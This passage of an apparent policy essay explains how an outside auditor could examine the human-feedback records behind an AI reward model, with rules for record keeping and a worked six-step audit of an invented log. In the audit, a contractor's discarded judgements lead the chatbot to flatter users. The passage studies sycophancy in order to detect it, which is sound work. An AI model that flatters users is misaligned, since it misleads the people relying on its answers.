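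| Method | What an outsider can verify | Largest model tested | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The checkpoints fit the declared data | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, before any retraining |
| Liu and Sharma | Each training step used the recorded data | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time |
| Schnabl and colleagues | A test result belongs to a particular model | 8 billion, compressed | About 48 times the price of ordinary processing |
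| Chantasantitam and colleagues | A model came from a particular dataset | 8 billion | Under 11% more time for common operations |
| Jin and colleagues | Sampled portions of fine-tuning were correct | 14 billion | 11–28% more time for the largest model |
| Liao and colleagues | A score came from a particular reward model | 8 billion | 50–206 seconds to produce each proof |

The leading developers' models are probably much larger than any of these. Size may become less of a barrier for methods based on secure hardware, since *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protected areas that span several graphics processors. However, secure hardware cannot show that the ratings were honest, because a training run on invented judgements would produce an equally valid signature.

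### Rules that an audit would depend on

An auditor can't inspect records that the developer has deleted, so the law would need to require developers to keep their records. The duty would have to begin when collection begins and cover discarded judgements and old guidelines as well as the final dataset. Developers can reuse comparisons for later models, so a sensible minimum retention period might be the working life of the last model trained on them. To limit the privacy risk, the developer could keep only records that identify raters by code and leave their names with the contractor.

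The duty would have to bind contractors too, because they may hold the pay records, working hours and chat messages that an auditor needs for comparison. In clinical trials, the drug company must get everyone involved to agree to inspections. AI developers could put a similar requirement in their labelling contracts and require contractors to pass it on to any firms they hire.

Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly audit, and they choose the firm themselves. The fee can't depend on the result, and the firm can't have recently sold the platform other services related to what it is auditing. Even so, *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) cites earlier research that found it unclear how independent the auditors are.

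Pollution auditing offers good evidence that payment affects auditors' honesty. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show the effect of payment alone. A regulator could adopt all of them by charging AI developers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and having some of their work repeated.

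Raters would need protection to speak freely to an auditor. EU whistleblower law now covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, including those who work for contractors. But contradictory guidelines or impossible time limits may not breach the Act, and many raters work outside the EU. Labelling contracts could state that confidentiality clauses don't apply to conversations with an auditor, and forbid contractors from dismissing anyone for taking part.

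Finally, the auditor would need a right to publish. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the risk assessments and audits published under that law as long, legalistic and often hard to understand, so publishing them doesn't guarantee that anyone learns much. Platforms may also remove confidential information from them. In an audit of human feedback, the developer could have a fixed period to point out personal data or trade secrets, and a regulator could settle disputes. The developer should not be able to block a finding that records were missing or that it had refused to show them.

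## Examining the records step by step

An auditor who has the records and good evidence that they are complete still has to interpret them. In an invented example, a log contains a million human feedback records from one year. Midway through the year, the developer changed its guidelines to encourage more emotional support for worried users. Two contractors, Alder and Birch, each supplied 250,000 records under the old guidelines and 250,000 under the new ones. The developer discarded a quarter of each of these four groups and trained its reward model on the remaining 750,000 records. Users have since complained that the chatbot flatters them.

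### Step 1: State the question

An auditor needs a more specific question than whether the data is "good", because the same log can pass one test and fail another. If raters like flattery and honestly choose flattering responses, their records accurately reflect their preferences but may contradict the guidelines. The question also determines which fields the auditor needs besides the prompt, the responses and the choice.

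| Question | Other fields needed | A result that would need explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Each rater's vote and broad background | One group's choices rarely survive into the training data |
| Sycophancy | Whether the rater wrote the prompt; guideline version | Raters favour agreement even when the user is wrong |
| Tampering | Rater ID, time, model version | A few people contradict everyone else on one kind of prompt |
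| Fidelity to guidelines | Guideline version and supervisors' advice | Choices stay the same when the instructions change |

Whether the rater wrote the prompt matters because people may favour a response that agrees with their own prompt. Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write prompts and rate responses.

Here, the auditor asks whether the data rewarded flattery and, if so, why. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that one response in each pair agrees with the user more than the other, and that the auditor can tell which. A real audit would also have to consider whether the user was right.

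Before opening the log, the auditor should decide what result would matter. In this case, the rule is to investigate any group of records that differs from the others by ten points or more. Without a rule set in advance, anyone who compares enough groups will find some that look unusual by chance. Among 40 groups with no real differences, about two will look unusual at the standard 5% threshold.

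### Step 2: Draw a sample

Nobody needs to read a million records to estimate a share. If an auditor draws n records at random and a share p of them has some feature, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin is widest when p is 50%, where a sample of 1,067 records gives a margin of 3 points. The size of the log hardly matters, so the same sample size would be enough for ten million records. The auditor draws 1,067 of the training records and finds that raters chose the more agreeable response in 59% of them. The true share is probably between 56% and 62%.

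Reading 50 records from each of 20 raters would be easier than reading 1,000 random records, but it would provide less information because each rater's choices tend to be similar. If differences between raters account for 10% of the variation in choices, those 1,000 records are only about as informative as 170 random ones.

Rare faults need a different calculation. Suppose the question were tampering, and someone had corrupted 0.5% of the log, or 5,000 records. The chance that 598 random records include at least one of them is

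1 − 0.995⁵⁹⁸ = 0.95.

The auditor must still recognise a corrupted record when reading it. An auditor who recognises half of the corrupted records would need to read 1,197 records for the same chance of spotting one, and an auditor who recognises a tenth would need to read about 6,000.

Even a careful reader may not know what counts as an error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) had three AI models check the same suspicious records from the HH-RLHF test set for wrong labels. All three agreed on only 48% of the records. One model reported 191 errors, but at least two models agreed on only 118, and all three on 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

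An auditor looking for rare faults can also search for suspicious records instead of drawing them at random. The method that Song and colleagues developed compares each record with the 15 whose prompts are most similar. A language model estimates how likely the recorded choice is, first without help and then after seeing one of the neighbours with its label:

shift = ln P(choice, given the neighbour) − ln P(choice).

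A strongly negative shift suggests that the two labels follow different rules. The program averages the shifts for each record, compares that average with those of neighbouring records, and flags the records at both extremes. A very high average is suspicious because it often means that the model initially assigned the label a low probability.

The researchers scored all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF in 9.7 GPU-hours. At that rate, a million records would take about 60 GPU-hours. They flagged 8,500 pairs, and an AI model judged the flagged label wrong in 32.4% of them, compared with 14.9% of randomly chosen pairs. But if 14.9% of the whole dataset is wrong by that standard, the flagged pairs contain only about one in nine of the errors. The method finds examples quickly, but the auditor still needs the random sample to estimate how common errors are. A record that contradicts its neighbours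 may also come from someone with an unusual but sincere opinion.

### Step 3: Measure inter-rater agreement

Two raters judged 100,000 of the pairs in the invented log and agreed on 72%, which is realistic. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time after OpenAI's screening.

Since two people tossing coins would agree on half of the pairs, auditors usually correct for chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

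κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa depends heavily on how much agreement is expected by chance. Suppose the screen always showed the newer model's response on the left, and both raters chose the left-hand response 80% of the time. They would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68% of pairs, and the same 72% observed agreement would give a kappa of only 0.13. The auditor therefore needs to know how the interface arranged the responses.

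Public datasets with several judgements per pair show similar or lower agreement. The best known is MultiPref, in which four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each judgement also includes the strength of the preference and separate choices for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. These kappas are weighted, so a disagreement counts for more the further apart the two answers are on the scale.

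Reading the disputed pairs is one way to tell mistakes from sincere disagreement. Zhang and colleagues read samples from both datasets and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten types, allowing more than one per pair. In MultiPref, preferences about response length contributed to 38% of disputes, unclear requests to 20%, and factual or other errors in the responses to 14%. For HelpSteer2, the figures were 44%, 22% and 24%. Most of these disputes were about taste or interpretation. However, the percentages are approximate, because when three of the researchers classified the same pairs separately, their kappa was just under 0.6.

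In the hypothetical log, the raters disagreed on 28,000 pairs. If the causes were as common as in MultiPref, length would have contributed to about 10,600 of the disagreements and errors to about 3,900. Discarding all 28,000 as noise would mostly remove differences in taste.

A statistical model can estimate which raters are more reliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each pair has a true preference, which may be a tie. Their program estimates how often each rater gives each answer for each possible truth, uses those rates to estimate the truth, and repeats both calculations until the results settle. The probability that the truth is t is proportional to

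P(t) × the product, over all raters, of P(that rater's answer, given t).

Suppose two raters who are each right 60% of the time prefer the warm response to the panicking presenter, and a third who is right 90% of the time prefers the blunt one. Leaving ties aside, the third rater outweighs the other two, because the odds that the warm response is better are 0.6² × 0.1 to 0.4² × 0.9, or 1 to 4.

Huang and colleagues applied this to MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters by code, and to HelpSteer2. The share of pairs classed as ties rose from about 12% under an ordinary vote to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. Giving disputed pairs less weight in training usually improved the models' results on automated benchmarks. For one Llama model trained on MultiPref, the win rate on a benchmark that adjusts for length rose from 35.6% to 38.3%.

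The results are weaker evidence about the people who supplied the labels. HelpSteer2 has no rater IDs, so the researchers treated all judgements in the same list position as one person's. This gave them six "raters", although NVIDIA had used about 1,000. In MultiPref, many of the lowest scores belonged to people who had judged very few items.

An auditor should also be wary of the assumption that a true preference exists. Huang and colleagues write that they don't use the term to mean a single objectively correct answer. But if three raters always preferred warmth and a fourth always preferred bluntness, the program would label the fourth unreliable, though that rater is consistent. It would even count their vote for a blunt response as evidence that the warm one is better.

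Repeated items can help separate mistakes from settled differences. Let s be how often a rater gives the same answer to the same pair on two occasions, and let a be the share of pairs on which two raters have the same settled view. If mistakes are independent and equally common everywhere, then

observed agreement = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s).

If raters repeat their own answers 90% of the time, 72% agreement between raters means that a is 0.775, so two raters hold different settled views on about 22% of pairs. If they repeat their answers only 72% of the time, a is 1, and mistakes alone explain the disagreement. The two cases need different remedies. Repeated questions should be spaced well apart because people may remember their earlier answers.

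Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building such checks into a dataset from the start by repeating items in later sessions, rewording the same content and randomizing the order of presentation. They suggest that even a small set of repeated items would help. However, raters can be consistent even when the guidelines are unclear. One rater may always read "helpful" as "informative", while another always reads it as "emotionally supportive".

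### Step 4: Have fresh raters judge a sample

The auditor gives each of the 1,067 sampled pairs to three new raters, along with the guidelines in force when the pair was first rated. The new raters don't see the original choice, and the auditor randomizes the order of the pairs and the position of the responses within each pair. If the original raters were careless or someone altered their choices, the new raters should reach different results.

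*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a useful extra stage in a project that re-labelled texts for factual consistency. Two experts worked independently, then discussed the items they disagreed on. They resolved nearly all of their disagreements. When an expert changed an answer, it was usually because they had missed a contradiction in the text. The few remaining disagreements may have been honest differences of interpretation. An auditor who adds this stage should keep the experts' first answers, because their answers are no longer independent after the discussion.

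de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, carried out something close to this step on 1,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF. Three new raters judged each pair under instructions adapted from Anthropic's. They matched the original label 59% of the time, which sounds poor, but Anthropic itself had reported only 63% agreement with its raters. The new raters also disagreed among themselves. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.25. If chance agreement is 50%, that corresponds to agreeing on about 62% of pairs. The original label was therefore almost as close to the new raters' choices as they were to one another's, so the result is weak evidence of errors in the original data.

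The researchers also blurred the text and made raters uncover it with the mouse, which showed what they read. Raters often skipped the ends of responses, especially those they rejected. This may help explain a bias Lambert describes, in which the beginning of a response influences the choice too much. That bias could favour responses that open with flattery. Raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word instead of 315. An auditor shouldn't assume that a long judgement time in a log shows care, since the rater may have been undecided.

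This step is affordable. de Langis and colleagues paid 300 people $3 each to judge ten pairs apiece, for a total of $900. For the invented log, 3,201 judgements at three minutes each would take 160 hours. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes the Community Alignment dataset, reports hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on the rater's country and education. At those rates, the new judgements would cost between $4,500 and $14,400.

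In the hypothetical log, the new raters agree with one another on 72% of pairs and with the original labels at the same rate. The auditor has found no sign that anyone falsified the labels, but still can't explain the flattery.

### Step 5: Compare groups and inspect the discards

The 1,067 sampled records include about 267 from each combination of contractor and guidelines, so each group's figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The auditor finds that raters preferred the more agreeable response in 73% of Birch's records under the new guidelines and 53–55% in the other groups, so Birch's later records need investigating under the auditor's rule.

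A difference between groups isn't always a fault. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) analyses 45,000 judgements by nearly 1,500 people on four tasks and concludes that a rater's background influences their answers. On the more subjective tasks, it treats these differences as valid views. If Birch's raters came from another country, the auditor would have to consider whether people there simply prefer a more agreeable style. Birch may also have received more requests from worried users. Comparing only pairs that both contractors judged would rule out that explanation.

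Contractors can also differ in how they use the scale. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test in which trained in-house raters and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same answer 70% of the time and opposite answers only 4.5% of the time. In the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other had a preference. An auditor who looked only at the 70% agreement rate could easily overstate how much the groups disagreed.

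None of these explanations fits the invented log, so the auditor turns to the records that the developer discarded:

| Group | Records before discards | Chose the more agreeable response | Records after discards | Chose the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, old guidelines | 250,000 | 53% | 187,500 | 53% |
| Birch, old guidelines | 250,000 | 54% | 187,500 | 54% |
| Alder, new guidelines | 250,000 | 55% | 187,500 | 55% |
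| Birch, new guidelines | 250,000 | 55% | 187,500 | 73% |

Birch's raters had made much the same choices as everyone else. In all 62,500 discarded records in the last group, the rater had preferred the less agreeable response. The reasons for exclusion show that a reviewer at Birch had taken "emotional support" to mean agreement and rejected these choices as breaches of the new guidelines. The developer had accepted the reviewer's decisions without checking them.

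The auditor would not have found this by measuring agreement with the fresh raters. They would have matched Birch's surviving labels about 73% of the time, almost the same as in the other groups, because every surviving label was honest. One clue would have been that the fresh raters picked the more agreeable response in only about 63% of those pairs, ten points less often than the original raters. The auditor should therefore compare which responses the two sets of raters chose, as well as how often they agreed.

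It is normal to discard many judgements. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, excluded about half of those they collected. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after improvements and to 0.791 after a final filter. The improvements included clearer guidelines, but the team also removed raters who often disagreed with others. Responses had up to five ratings each, and the team kept only the three that agreed most.

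Keeping only the three closest of five answers raises agreement even if quality stays the same. When five people choose between two responses, at least three must make the same choice, so this rule would give perfect agreement even if all five chose at random. HelpSteer2 used a five-point scale, which weakens the effect. Without the discarded judgements, nobody can tell how much of the rise in agreement came from clearer guidelines.

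NVIDIA later made part of this check possible. Zhang and colleagues, who include members of the HelpSteer2 team, released the individual judgements in which they found so many differences in taste. The release includes judgements on pairs that the original dataset had left out because of high disagreement.

### Step 6: Retrain the reward model

The auditor now has a suspect but doesn't know how much it affected the model. To find out, the auditor trains the same reward model several times on different versions of the data. If agreeableness were the only difference between responses, the Bradley–Terry formula would give these results:

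| Training data | More agreeable response chosen | Extra reward for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's 750,000 records | 59% | 0.36 |
| Without Birch's records under the new guidelines | 54% | 0.16 |
| Without the same number of random records | 59% | 0.36 |
| The full log, with all the discards restored | 54% | 0.17 |

Removing the suspect records cuts the extra reward by more than half. The random removal, a control, shows that having less data didn't cause the change. Restoring the discards has nearly the same effect and keeps the honest work of Birch's raters, so it is the better remedy. Some reward for agreement remains either way, because raters in every group slightly preferred agreement.

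The real effects of correcting labels can be much smaller. Song and colleagues corrected the HH-RLHF labels that an AI model had judged wrong, then retrained a nine-billion-parameter model on the data with direct preference optimisation. The retrained model's accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.45% to 68.96%. Deleting all the flagged records without checking them worked nearly as well, though it removed 4,969 pairs that the AI model had considered consistent. On 142 test items whose labels the researchers had reversed, accuracy rose by up to 3.5 points, or five items. Each of these figures comes from one full training run. They also trained five copies on corrected data and five on the original data for the last part of the run, and every copy trained on corrected data did better on the reversed items.

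An auditor shouldn't treat a label as wrong just because it conflicts with a reward model's prediction. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all of HH-RLHF and then reversing the 25% of labels that conflicted with its predictions. A model trained on the reversed labels improved more than one trained on the originals. But if raters sincerely disagree on about a quarter of pairs, many of the conflicting labels will be honest judgments. Reversing them makes the data more uniform and erases minority views.

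A change in the reward model also doesn't prove that the chatbot would have behaved differently. The best test would be to repeat the final stage of training, but that may be too expensive. A cheaper test is to have the chatbot write 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts, then compare the responses that the old and new reward models score highest. If the old model's top-scoring responses are consistently more flattering, the discards probably contributed to the problem.

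### How far documentation would get

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for describing data and training. These could save an auditor a lot of time, but they don't contain the records.

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed a form for describing whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) introduced *CrowdWorkSheets*, a list of questions about crowdsourced labelling. The questions cover the exact instructions, how the developer selected and paid the raters, how individual answers relate to the final labels, and whether the developer analysed patterns of disagreement.

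Reward Reports cover the whole system and are updated as it changes. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) divides them into six sections: basic details, the purpose of the reward, the people affected, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. One question in the reports is whether the developer reweights, filters or discards data. A changelog records each update and the reason for it, so it could have shown the auditor when Birch's guidelines changed. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) recommends the reports as a tool for regulators as well as designers.

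| Form | Steps it would help with | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Data statements | Choosing fields (1) and comparing rater groups (5) | Researchers have completed them for their own datasets |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Choosing fields (1), interpreting agreement (3), instructing fresh raters (4) and comparing groups (5) | The paper's worked example is an invented dataset of 20,000 tweets |
| Reward Reports | Choosing fields (1), tracing changes and discards (5) and planning the retraining (6) | The proposers wrote four, including one on Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot with help from its designers |

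*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) includes a completed data statement for 200 Twitter posts. It reports that the 60 raters were adults in the United Kingdom who earned at least £16 an hour, and that the researchers recorded no further demographic details. Although the statement is helpful, an auditor couldn't use it to compare men's ratings with women's, or older raters' with younger raters'.

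According to the Reward Reports project page, many questions remain about how to apply the form to different systems. No leading developer appears to have published any of the three forms for its preference log.

In the invented case, a developer could have completed all three honestly without knowing about the problem at Birch. It would have reported, based on its log, that it discarded a quarter of its records for breaching the guidelines. The auditor found the mistake by comparing the discarded choices with the ones that remained.

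### When a model supplied the labels

All six steps become less informative if most of the training signal is AI feedback. Suppose the invented developer had used nine comparisons from a judge model for every human one, and the judge picked the more agreeable response 70% of the time. The more agreeable response would then be picked in about 69% of all comparisons, and correcting the fault at Birch would lower that figure by half a percentage point. An auditor who had examined only the human records would have missed the main cause.

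Sampling works as well for AI labels as for human ones, but high agreement may show only that the same model gave the same answer twice. New human raters are more useful here because they can show where the AI judge departs from people's preferences. In the group comparison, the auditor would compare versions of the judge and its instructions, including any that the developer tried and abandoned, instead of contractors and guidelines.

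Models now also write some of the instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how several language models produced guidelines for individual preference pairs, along with labels such as whether the question was objective. People checked a random 500 and rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. This is reasonable evidence that most of the guidelines made sense, but the check could miss a slight preference for warmth in all of them, since each could look sensible by itself.

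Some of the evidence may be missing from the developer's log. If another company made the judge model, its scores partly reflect the preferences of that company's raters, whose records the auditor has no right to see. When a judge model scores new responses during reinforcement learning, the comparisons may also go unrecorded unless the developer chooses to save them.

A language model used to check another model's labels can share that model's faults. Song and colleagues warn that their AI models may have agreed with one another partly because language models have similar built-in preferences. If both models favoured flattering answers, an auditor might find very few of the resulting errors.
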